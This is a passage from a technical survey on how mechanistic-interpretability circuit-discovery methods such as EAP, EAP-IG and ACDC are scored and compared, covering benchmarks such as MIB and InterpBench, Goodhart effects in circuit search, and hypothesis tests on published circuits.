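The win count isn't robust either. Four of the five wins are by 0.03 or less, and two are by 0.01. If a gap of 0.01 counts as a tie, the count becomes three wins each.

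MIB's leaderboard shows a plain average and a second score that passes each CMD through a sigmoid before averaging, so that no column dominates. The sigmoid is almost linear for values this small, so it hardly reduces the influence of the two bad columns. By the same arithmetic, EAP still leads on the second score, 0.519 to 0.523.

On the private test set, EAP-IG-activations has 6 wins, 3 ties and 2 losses, and the means are nearly equal at 0.094 and 0.092. Most of the change comes from EAP, whose CMD on ARC Easy in Llama-3.1 rises from 0.11 to 0.20. EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.068 on both sets.

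Based on these results, I'd choose EAP-IG-inputs, as Mueller and colleagues do. It has the lowest mean and is no more than 0.05 worse than EAP in any column. Someone who works only on IOI-like tasks has good reason to use EAP-IG-activations.

The average also depends on the mix of columns. Four of the eleven columns use IOI and five use Llama-3.1. This mix largely reflects which models can do which tasks and was not chosen to match a particular use. GPT-2 small, for instance, gets 6% on multiple choice.

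### New prompts for the same task

MIB's private IOI set has new templates, names, objects and places, so it tests whether a ranking depends on the wording. For the methods above, it mostly doesn't, as no IOI score changes by more than 0.01 between the public and private sets. But the prompts in both sets share the same basic structure, and larger changes can have a much bigger effect.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the published IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names. DoubleIO inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and TripleIO mentions Mary once more. A rule that suppresses repeated names should fail on both versions.

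| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Circuit ÷ model | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The circuit seems to solve the harder prompts better than the model does. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the full model, both repeated names reach the heads that detect duplicates, and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two names. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate-detecting heads, because only "John" was repeated in the prompts used to find the circuit. Mean ablation cuts the path from the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore suppress "John" every time, which happens to be correct.

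Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the two variants. The new circuits reused every head in the original and shared 92% and 85% of its edges. The researchers conclude that the original circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That seems fair for the heads, but it isn't true of the circuit's behavior, since a ratio of 2.586 is very far from 1. A comparison that treats higher logit differences as better would count this failure as an improvement.

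Even ordinary IOI prompts may not all use the same circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer and identifies which earlier components made each attention head attend where it did. It repeats this step backward through the model, and needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

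The resulting circuits fall into clusters. In GPT-2 small they depend heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording. Heads in different clusters receive different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways to identify the right name. The GPT-2 small result fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the published circuit scores higher when the repeated name comes first.

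Changing the mix of families like these could reverse a ranking. Suppose method A has a faithfulness of 0.9 on one family and 0.5 on another, and method B has 0.7 on both. If we average over prompts, A ranks above B when the first family makes up more than half of the test set and below B when it makes up less.

However, two circuits can look different and still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits that differed with token frequency but worked interchangeably. A stronger test is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and run it on another kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) did this with EAP-IG for 136 pairs of task variants across three models. The variants kept the task but changed its syntax, complexity or domain, for example by going from two people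 to three in IOI. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only when faithfulness fell by more than the estimated noise.

Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For IOI alone, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. Faithfulness can drop sharply, as in entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box. A Qwen2.5-7B circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other.

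A method can get a good average score on a mixed test set by joining two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on a half-and-half mix of arithmetic and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The single circuit it returned scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, while the circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic.

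Most of these studies track one method's circuits across prompts. Few compare several methods, so there is little direct evidence on how often changing the template reverses a ranking. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares EAP-IG with a related method, CEAP, but on fresh samples of prompts from the same template. It measures how many edges the resulting circuits share. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable, at a similar level of faithfulness. A faithfulness score alone would miss this difference, though it isn't a rank reversal.

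Resampling matters because the effect of an edge varies between prompts, even when researchers measure it exactly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows this for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small. Averaging over a limited set of prompts leaves some error in each edge's score, and because a cutoff decides which edges are kept, small errors can change which edges appear in the circuit.

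### Worst cases and mismatched pairs

Averages can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in the published circuits for IOI, Docstring and greater-than. For each task, they paired every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs on all million pairs. With this pairing, the place and the object in an IOI prompt could change as well as the names. They also ran a version with the usual matched pairs.

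| Circuit | Mean KL, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean KL, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The IOI circuit is the worst of the three with arbitrary pairs, but better than the Docstring circuit with matched ones. Switching from the mean to the maximum doesn't change the order in either case. The reversal comes entirely from how the researchers paired the prompts. (These are circuits rather than methods, and the Docstring circuit is in a different model, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

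The IOI circuit also fails differently on arbitrary and matched pairs. In the ten worst arbitrary pairs, its most likely next word is usually "them", a natural continuation of a corrupted prompt in which a third person gives something to the first two. In the ten worst matched pairs, it always repeats the giver's name. In three of those ten, the corrupted prompt also happens to contain that name, which a stricter prompt generator would prevent.

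Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend arbitrary pairs by pointing out that the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on the place or object, so changing them shouldn't matter if the explanation is complete. This is a good test of a claim to explain the model's whole output. It's a less fair test of a circuit meant to explain only the choice between two names, because the ablation then disturbs information that the circuit was never meant to carry.

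The choice of clean prompts also matters. The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because components outside the circuit become active in those contexts. The data contain only eight objects, so other weaknesses could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Choosing and reporting a task set

The choice of corrupted prompt should depend on the research question. Swapping the giver suits a study of how a model decides which name to avoid, while random names suit a study of how it carries a particular name to the output. A paper should print an example pair of prompts, report the model's accuracy on both prompts where both have an answer, and use the same pairs for every method.

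The clean prompts should vary in the ways the intended use varies. For IOI, that means at least both name orders and several templates, with scores reported for each group as well as the average. If a method leads in one group and trails in another, the breakdown is more useful than the average. Testing each circuit on the other groups' prompts helps show whether the groups need different circuits.

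A researcher can look for a few bad cases with a small random sample. If they draw 59 prompt pairs at random, the largest error among them exceeds the true 95th percentile of the error with probability $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or about 95%. Reaching the same probability for the 99th percentile takes 299 pairs. The sample does not bound the largest possible error, and the result covers only the kinds of prompts sampled.

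When comparing methods over several tasks, researchers should choose the aggregation rule before they see the results, and publish the whole table so that readers can apply a different rule. Averages should cover the same columns for every method. UGS has CMD scores in only three of MIB's columns, where it averages about 0.087 and EAP-IG-activations averages 0.03 (lower is better). Over all eleven columns, EAP-IG-activations averages 0.095, so comparing that figure with UGS's three-column average makes UGS look slightly better.

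## Scoring a circuit by its structure or by its behaviour

A good CMD doesn't show that a circuit contains the edges the model uses. Researchers who have a reference circuit can check for those edges directly, so they can rank the same methods by structure as well as by behaviour. A structural score measures how well a method recovers the reference edges, and a behavioural score measures how well the returned circuit reproduces the model's output.

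### When the two scores must agree

If a method returns exactly the reference circuit, and that circuit is faithful under the ablation used in the test, its structural and behavioural scores are both perfect. A perfect behavioural score implies a perfect structural score only if no other circuit of the same size or smaller is equally faithful. Otherwise a method can reproduce the model's behaviour with different edges.

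That condition fails when the model has redundant routes. Suppose a model sends the answer along two routes, each three edges long, and either route is enough. (GPT-2's backup name movers come close to this.) Method A returns one complete route, while Method B returns two edges from each.

| | Reference edges found | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3 of 6 | 1 |
| Method B | 4 of 6 | 0 |

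Method B scores higher on structure, but both routes in its circuit are broken, so nothing reaches the output. Method A scores higher on behaviour, although its circuit misses half of the mechanism.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reference edge, so it depends on the whole ranking and not on any one circuit. Suppose a model has 32,000 edges, 1,000 of them in the reference, and a method ranks 1,000 wrong edges first and all the reference edges next. Each reference edge still outranks 30,000 of the 31,000 other edges, so the AUROC is 0.97 even though the method's 1,000-edge circuit contains no reference edges.

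### AUROC against CMD in MIB

The sharpest published disagreement between the two kinds of score is in MIB. Mueller and colleagues computed AUROC on their model with a known IOI circuit, and computed CMD on ordinary language models. The table shows AUROC beside two of the CMD columns for IOI. NAP is NAP-IG without the integrated gradients. Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita, runs no ablations and keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input.

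| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
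| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC, well below that of random scores. EAP with mean ablation has a better AUROC than EAP with resample ablation but does much worse on CMD. Information flow routes ties with EAP-IG-inputs on AUROC, although its CMD is fourteen times as large. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between AUROC and CMD on GPT-2 small is −0.03, where 1 would be full agreement.

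However, the two columns come from different models. The model scored by AUROC has six layers with four heads each and implements a simplified IOI circuit, while GPT-2 small is larger and learned the task from ordinary text. The difference between the columns could therefore be due to the model as easily as to the kind of score.

The Qwen-2.5 column suggests that the result depends heavily on the model. Exact edge patching does badly there too, so its reversal disappears. The rank correlation between AUROC and CMD rises to 0.65, above the correlation between the two CMD columns (0.47). Ten methods are too few for precise estimates, and several are variants of EAP. Still, GPT-2 small is the exception in these results, and anyone who cites the table as proof that structure and behaviour disagree would need to explain why the disagreement mostly disappears in Qwen-2.5.

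The individual AUROCs also call for some caution. Random scores should average 0.5, so a baseline of 0.44 suggests that chance can move AUROC by several hundredths on this small model, which could account for the 0.05 gap between mean and resample ablation. Exact patching's 0.28 is too far below 0.5 to dismiss as chance. Its scores contain information but in the wrong order, and reversing the list would give 0.72, almost the same as EAP's 0.73. A possible cause is a sign error in signed scores, which would be easy to check.

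Scoring several methods by both structure and behaviour on the same model would remove the confound, but MIB's tables give no CMD or CPR for the six-layer model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROC for five methods on models with known circuits, but measures behaviour only for the true circuits and those that ACDC finds.

### EAP against EAP-IG in one model

Hanna and colleagues compared structure and behaviour within one model, GPT-2 small, although without a known circuit. They ran EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks, which included IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), naming the country of a capital, and hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems").

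When the search used the task's own measure, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. EAP-IG led by about 0.1 on greater-than at small circuit sizes and by at least 0.2 on capitals at every size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges.

Two of the tasks, IOI and greater-than, have reference circuits that humans found, and on these tasks the methods rank fairly similarly by structure and by behaviour. On IOI, EAP and EAP-IG recover reference edges about equally well, and both level off at a faithfulness of about 0.6. On greater-than, EAP-IG is better on both scores. But a circuit can overlap heavily with the reference and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contains 90% of the IOI reference nodes has a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding figure for greater-than is 51%.

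The rankings do reverse on subject-verb agreement, where Hanna and colleagues used the exact-patching circuit as the reference. At about 250 edges and above, EAP's circuit overlaps with the reference more than EAP-IG's does. Yet at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit is very unfaithful, while the EAP-IG and exact-patching circuits work well. The likely cause is a single missing edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which a structural score counts as one error among hundreds. Without that edge, many of the heads that EAP selects receive no clean input, and Hanna and colleagues prune such heads because they can't contribute anything. At 100 and 200 edges, this pruning removes EAP's whole circuit.

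Even structural measures can disagree with each other. Hanna and colleagues compared the edge scores of both methods with those from exact patching in three ways:

- Pearson correlation, which large scores dominate, favours EAP-IG on every task, with values above 0.8.
- Kendall correlation, which counts every pair of edges equally, favours EAP.
- Overlap among the top edges generally favours EAP-IG only up to about 50 edges.

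Most of the 32,491 edges hardly matter to any task, so Kendall correlation mainly measures the order of irrelevant edges. Whether a small circuit works depends on the few edges ranked highest, so the Kendall result deserves little weight when choosing between two methods that will return small circuits.

Overlap partly predicts behaviour. When Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, node overlap between two circuits correlated with faithfulness at 0.86. But most of this correlation comes from easy cases, pairs that share almost no nodes or almost all of them. The hypernymy and capital circuits have a moderate overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The hypernymy circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit reaches only 0.2 on hypernymy. A symmetric measure of overlap gives the same value in both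 directions, so it can't predict both results. Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, which is asymmetric, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

A high faithfulness score may also be misleading. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while neither circuit based on exact patching came close. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out important heads that hurt performance, in which case its perfect score is partly due to those omissions.

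### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Two circuits can also differ in structure without differing in behaviour. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They varied only the tokens, drawing them from four bands of training-data frequency or, in a control condition, sampling them in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

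The circuits looked specialized in their structure. Each band had its own edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But edges specific to one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. They call this mismatch between structure and behaviour "phantom specialization".

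Repeated runs within the same band also returned different edges, and these differences did not affect how the circuits functioned either. If several circuits work equally well and the reference contains only one of them, a method's structural score, and so its ranking, depends partly on which one its search finds. Two runs of the same method could get different AUROCs even though their circuits behave alike. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which would make structural comparisons more stable.

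A test may find no difference because it can't detect one, so Makou and colleagues added a positive control. They trained small transformers on a synthetic task with two cues. One cue means the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Direct ablations confirmed that six trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. The researchers then ran their usual pipeline on these models, and it detected both the structural and the functional difference.

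The control shows that the pipeline can detect specialization. But copying and table lookup are very different mechanisms, so the pipeline could still miss a subtle difference in Pythia. For the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting a band's accuracy advantage, that advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits also connect whole components, so the study can't detect specialization by token position or by features inside a component. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found different edges that transfer broadly.

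### Edges that a circuit gets for free

Makou and colleagues also found that behavioural scores depend on which edges the test leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the method selected, while source-level evaluation also keeps every other outgoing edge of the nodes where those edges start. Source-level evaluation raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The edge counts make the size of the effect less surprising. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send output to others (the input, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 32,491 edges, so the average node has about 207 outgoing edges. If a circuit has 16 edges, each from a different node, source-level evaluation would keep about 3,300 edges, or about a tenth of the model's total.

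This could reverse a ranking between methods. Suppose two methods each select 100 edges, but one draws them from 50 nodes and the other from 20. At source level, the circuits would have roughly 10,000 and 4,000 edges, so the first method gets far more help from edges it didn't select. Makou and colleagues compared circuits from one algorithm, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. MIB avoids the problem by counting all of a selected node's outgoing edges when Mueller and colleagues calculate the circuit's size.

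Extra edges don't always raise a circuit's score. For example, the published IOI circuit scored lower under node ablation, which leaves extra connections in place, than under edge ablation. It is safest to compare methods at edge level, using the same rule for each.

### Errors in human-found circuits

A structural score assumes that the reference circuit is correct, and there is good reason to doubt this for circuits that humans found. Gupta and colleagues checked the IOI reference circuit in GPT-2 small by resample-ablating one component at a time on 10,000 prompts and counting how often the model's answer changed. Ablating a component in the circuit changed the answer on 2.8% of prompts on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

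A small effect inside the circuit isn't necessarily an error, because a backup name mover does little until another component fails. A large effect outside it is harder to justify. The most extreme case is the first layer's MLP, whose ablation changed 99.9% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues left it out of those averages because Wang and colleagues had not studied it. The reference used in the ACDC comparison doesn't include it either. A method that correctly identifies this MLP as essential therefore gains nothing on IOI, or loses points if the scorer counts MLPs. Hanna and colleagues excluded MLPs from their IOI comparison for this reason. The edge that ruined EAP's results on subject-verb agreement leads into the same MLP, so the IOI reference could not have revealed that weakness.

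Systematic omissions from the reference are worse than random errors because they favour methods that miss the same things the original researchers missed. Random errors would mostly pull all methods towards the same middling score.

Some reference circuits also score poorly on behavioural metrics. The Docstring reference ranked fourth of five circuits on both KL divergence and logit difference. When a reference reproduces the model poorly, a method's low structural score against it may count in the method's favour.

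### Circuits known by construction

Compiled or specially trained models avoid human error, though in the Tracr case described earlier the ablation still determined which edges were correct. To build the InterpBench models, Gupta and colleagues start from a small program and assign each of its steps to particular heads or MLPs in a new transformer. They then train the transformer with three losses. The first rewards correct answers. For the second, they replace an assigned component's activations with those from a second input, and the loss penalises the model unless its output changes exactly as the program's would. For the third, they do the same swap on a component outside the circuit, and the loss penalises the model unless its output stays correct.

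Gupta and colleagues trained the main 16 models until they passed both kinds of swap on all validation examples. The circuits are correct by that standard, but some do badly on an ordinary faithfulness test. The table shows six of the 16. Its second column gives the largest share of outputs that changed when any single component outside the true circuit was mean-ablated. The other columns give accuracy when all those components were ablated together.

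| Model | Largest single effect | All outside mean-ablated | All outside zero-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 36, classification | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Case 35, classification | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Case 37, classification | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Case 26, classification | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Case 4, regression | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Case 3, regression | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

In case 26, no component outside the circuit matters by itself, but ablating them all makes more than a third of the answers wrong. Training swapped these components one at a time, so it didn't force them to be harmless together. Gupta and colleagues also point out that ablating many components at once can push activations far from anything the model normally produces.

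The true circuit's score of zero in case 3 overstates how badly it fails, because an output in a regression task counts as changed if it moves by 0.05 or more. The circuit scores 84% with a tolerance of 0.25 and 99% with a tolerance of 0.5.

Ranking methods by behaviour could put a less accurate method first. In case 26, a method that returned exactly the true circuit would score 64% on behaviour. A method that returned the true circuit plus enough irrelevant components would score higher, since keeping the whole model gives 100%.

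The table can also be read as evidence against the supposed ground truth. In case 4, zero-ablating the median component outside the circuit changes 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that such effects may mean their circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A circuit "known by construction" has passed the swaps used in training, but it may fail other interventions.

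Switching to constructed references also changed the ranking of methods. The earlier comparison on human-found circuits had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the 16 constructed models, a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from node-level subnetwork probing about 74% of the time (p = 0.0004). ACDC's advantage over EAP-IG was not significant (p = 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods are equally good on these tasks, but a non-significant result from 16 models cannot establish that.

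Plain EAP came last, with ACDC ahead in 91% of such pairings. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models and suspect that training to perfect accuracy caused them. On the classification tasks, the loss probably contributes too, because they ran EAP with cross-entropy. Its slope is close to zero when a model is confidently right, much like that of KL divergence on the clean run. This can't explain the regression tasks, where they used absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink as the error does. Mueller and colleagues used logit difference on their own constructed model, where EAP has a respectable AUROC of 0.73. The output measure can therefore affect a method's score even when the correct circuit is known.

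### Choosing between the two scores

Behaviour is the better main score for a natural model such as GPT-2, because no reference circuit is known for certain to be correct and the circuits humans have found contain systematic gaps. A researcher who wants a small circuit that reproduces the model on a task can also use a faithful circuit without knowing whether it is unique.

Faithfulness is much weaker evidence that a particular set of heads is the model's mechanism. Makou and colleagues found many different circuits that worked about equally well, and exhaustive searches in toy models have found several circuits that meet all the usual criteria. A method that also recovers known structure is a better choice for anyone who needs to know which components are involved, for example to monitor or remove them. The constructed models are the best test so far of whether a method can do this, although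 they are tiny and each performs only one task.

Computing both scores on the same constructed model would be more informative than computing either alone. MIB already has the edge rankings for its six-layer model, so computing CMD there would take little extra work. The comparison should include the true circuit. If the true circuit doesn't score near the top among circuits of its size, the behavioural score on that model measures something other than recovery of the circuit.

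## When circuit search optimizes the score it is judged by

Many circuit methods choose edges by minimizing almost the same quantity that researchers later use to compare the circuits. A method may win such a comparison because it found more of the model's mechanism or only because it is a better optimizer, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization. In circuit search, the goal is to find the components that the model uses, and the proxy is usually faithfulness.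 The paper describes four variants of the effect, two of which apply directly to circuit search.

The regressional variant is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal. A circuit with a very high $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it has probably also been lucky. If $G$ and the noise are both normally distributed and the noise averages zero, the best estimate of $G$ is

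$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \mu + r\,(M - \mu), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where $\mu$ is the average circuit's value. When $r$ is the same for every method, the ranking survives. But suppose circuits average 0.70, method A scores 0.95 on a few prompts ($r = 0.5$) and method B scores 0.90 on many ($r = 0.9$). The estimates are then about 0.83 for A and 0.88 for B, so the apparent winner is probably worse.

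Normal noise is otherwise fairly harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the noise has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the highest values of $M$. Per-prompt faithfulness has occasional extreme outliers, so it might behave this way. If it does, a search that maximized average faithfulness would mostly select for those outliers.

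In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. Logit difference enters that range once it exceeds the model's own value, as it did in the small subgraphs that scored above 15. Testing on more prompts reduces selection on noise, but it would not return those subgraphs' scores to the range where logit difference tracks the goal.

### The mask objective

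In the version of subnetwork probing that Conmy and colleagues use, training looks for the mask $m$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G(x_i)\,\|\,H_m(x_i, x'_i)\big) + \lambda\, S(m)$$

Here $G(x_i)$ is now the full model's output on clean prompt $x_i$, and $H_m(x_i, x'_i)$ is the output when the masked components take their activations from the corrupted prompt $x'_i$. The penalty $S(m)$ grows with the number of components the mask keeps, and $\lambda$ weights this penalty. Conmy and colleagues ran the method at 32 values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 250, to get circuits of different sizes.

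The methods were then compared on continuing a repeated sequence by plotting each circuit's KL divergence on held-out prompts against its number of edges. These two measures are nearly the same as the two terms of the objective. The only differences were that the prompts were new, the mask values were rounded to 0 or 1, and size was measured in edges instead of components.

ACDC optimizes the same objective without training a mask. It deletes an edge if the KL divergence rises by less than $\tau$, which is exactly when the deletion lowers $D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \tau\,|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of edges left. So ACDC makes a single greedy pass over this penalized objective, with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$. Edge pruning and UGS also train their masks to keep the circuit's output close to the model's, and UGS does worse relative to other methods when the score is CPR instead of CMD. EAP instead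 ranks every edge once, from a gradient, and never checks how a whole circuit performs. When a method that trains a mask beats EAP on KL divergence, part of its lead may come from having trained on that measure.

### When the best score belongs to the wrong circuit

A perfect optimizer can still return the wrong circuit. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy model in which two heads output $x$ and $y$, and the MLP computes

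$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is an OR gate, so the result is 1 if either head outputs 1. On the test prompt both heads do, and the true circuit includes both.

Zero-ablating one head leaves the output at 1, so a circuit with only one head matches the model as well as the true circuit does. It also has a smaller penalty, so it scores better on the objective at any positive $\lambda$. ACDC deleted the first head it visited and then had to keep the other, so it returned one head. Subnetwork probing also returned one head, plus several unnecessary nodes. HISP found neither head because the ReLU is flat when both are on, which makes the gradient zero.

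A better gradient estimate could fix HISP's failure, but a better search would not change ACDC's result, which follows from its objective. GPT-2's backup name movers are similarly redundant, so the problem isn't confined to toy models.

### Searching a scrambled network

Conmy and colleagues also tested whether the methods find circuits where none should exist, because earlier work on networks with random weights had shown that a subnetwork can produce the right outputs without reflecting how the model reached them. They made a reset network by shuffling the head dimension of the query, key and value matrices in every layer, along with any MLP biases. This destroys the learned behaviour but preserves many properties of the activations, such as their average size in each layer. Each method then searched the reset network for a subgraph whose output matched that of the original trained network.

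The small model had two layers of eight attention heads and 305 edges, and its task was again to continue a repeated sequence. All the methods reached much lower KL divergence on the trained network than on the reset one, so their scores depend partly on what the model has learned. But HISP and subnetwork probing with zero ablation also reduced the divergence on the reset network, as did subnetwork probing with resample ablation to some extent. Conmy and colleagues conclude that HISP and subnetwork probing are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

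The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one small model, and Conmy and colleagues describe the differences in words and plots without summary numbers. Some of the improvement could also have occurred without the method hallucinating a mechanism. A scrambled head adds noise to the output, so a method can lower the divergence by switching such heads off.

Zero ablation generally gave all three methods lower loss on this task. It did so on the scrambled network too, so at least part of its advantage does not come from recovering what the model learned.

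### Published circuits under stricter tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through tests that go beyond average faithfulness. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
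- Independence: after ablation of the circuit, what remains of the model should have task scores that are statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. An edge fails if the data show that its effect does not exceed 90% of these random effects.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model |
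|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Tracr, reverse | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |

(Induction is the repeated-sequence task. The Docstring circuit passes minimality in the main text of the paper and fails it in an appendix, which reports that fewer than half of its edges are significant.)

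The induction circuit is the most relevant because ACDC found it, using zero ablation, while the circuits for the other three language tasks come from manual analysis. It does best of the four, which favours optimization. Its pass on minimality is weaker evidence than it seems, since ACDC had already deleted the edges whose removal hardly changed the output, and Shi and colleagues tested the circuit with the same zero ablation. Its pass on independence is better evidence because ACDC doesn't optimize for independence. However, a circuit passes that test when the test detects no dependence, and the induction data have only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test would miss a real dependence.

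The equivalence test measures how often a circuit outperforms the model, regardless of the margin, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails completely.

The published circuits are still far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues compared each with 100 random circuits at various sizes. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random ones with 30%. Yet about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, can be removed without much loss of faithfulness. An optimizer with a sparsity penalty would drop such edges, and its circuit would then score lower when compared with the published one.

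With resample ablation on IOI and greater-than, ablating only the circuit surprisingly did more damage than ablating the whole model. This is probably because ablating everything amounts to an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, while ablating only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

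### How many circuits can score perfectly

In small enough networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every subgraph as its own network and found 85 that still gave the right answer on all the validation data.

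They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit its neurons' activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 such readings. They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with 159 minimal matches in total.

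As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

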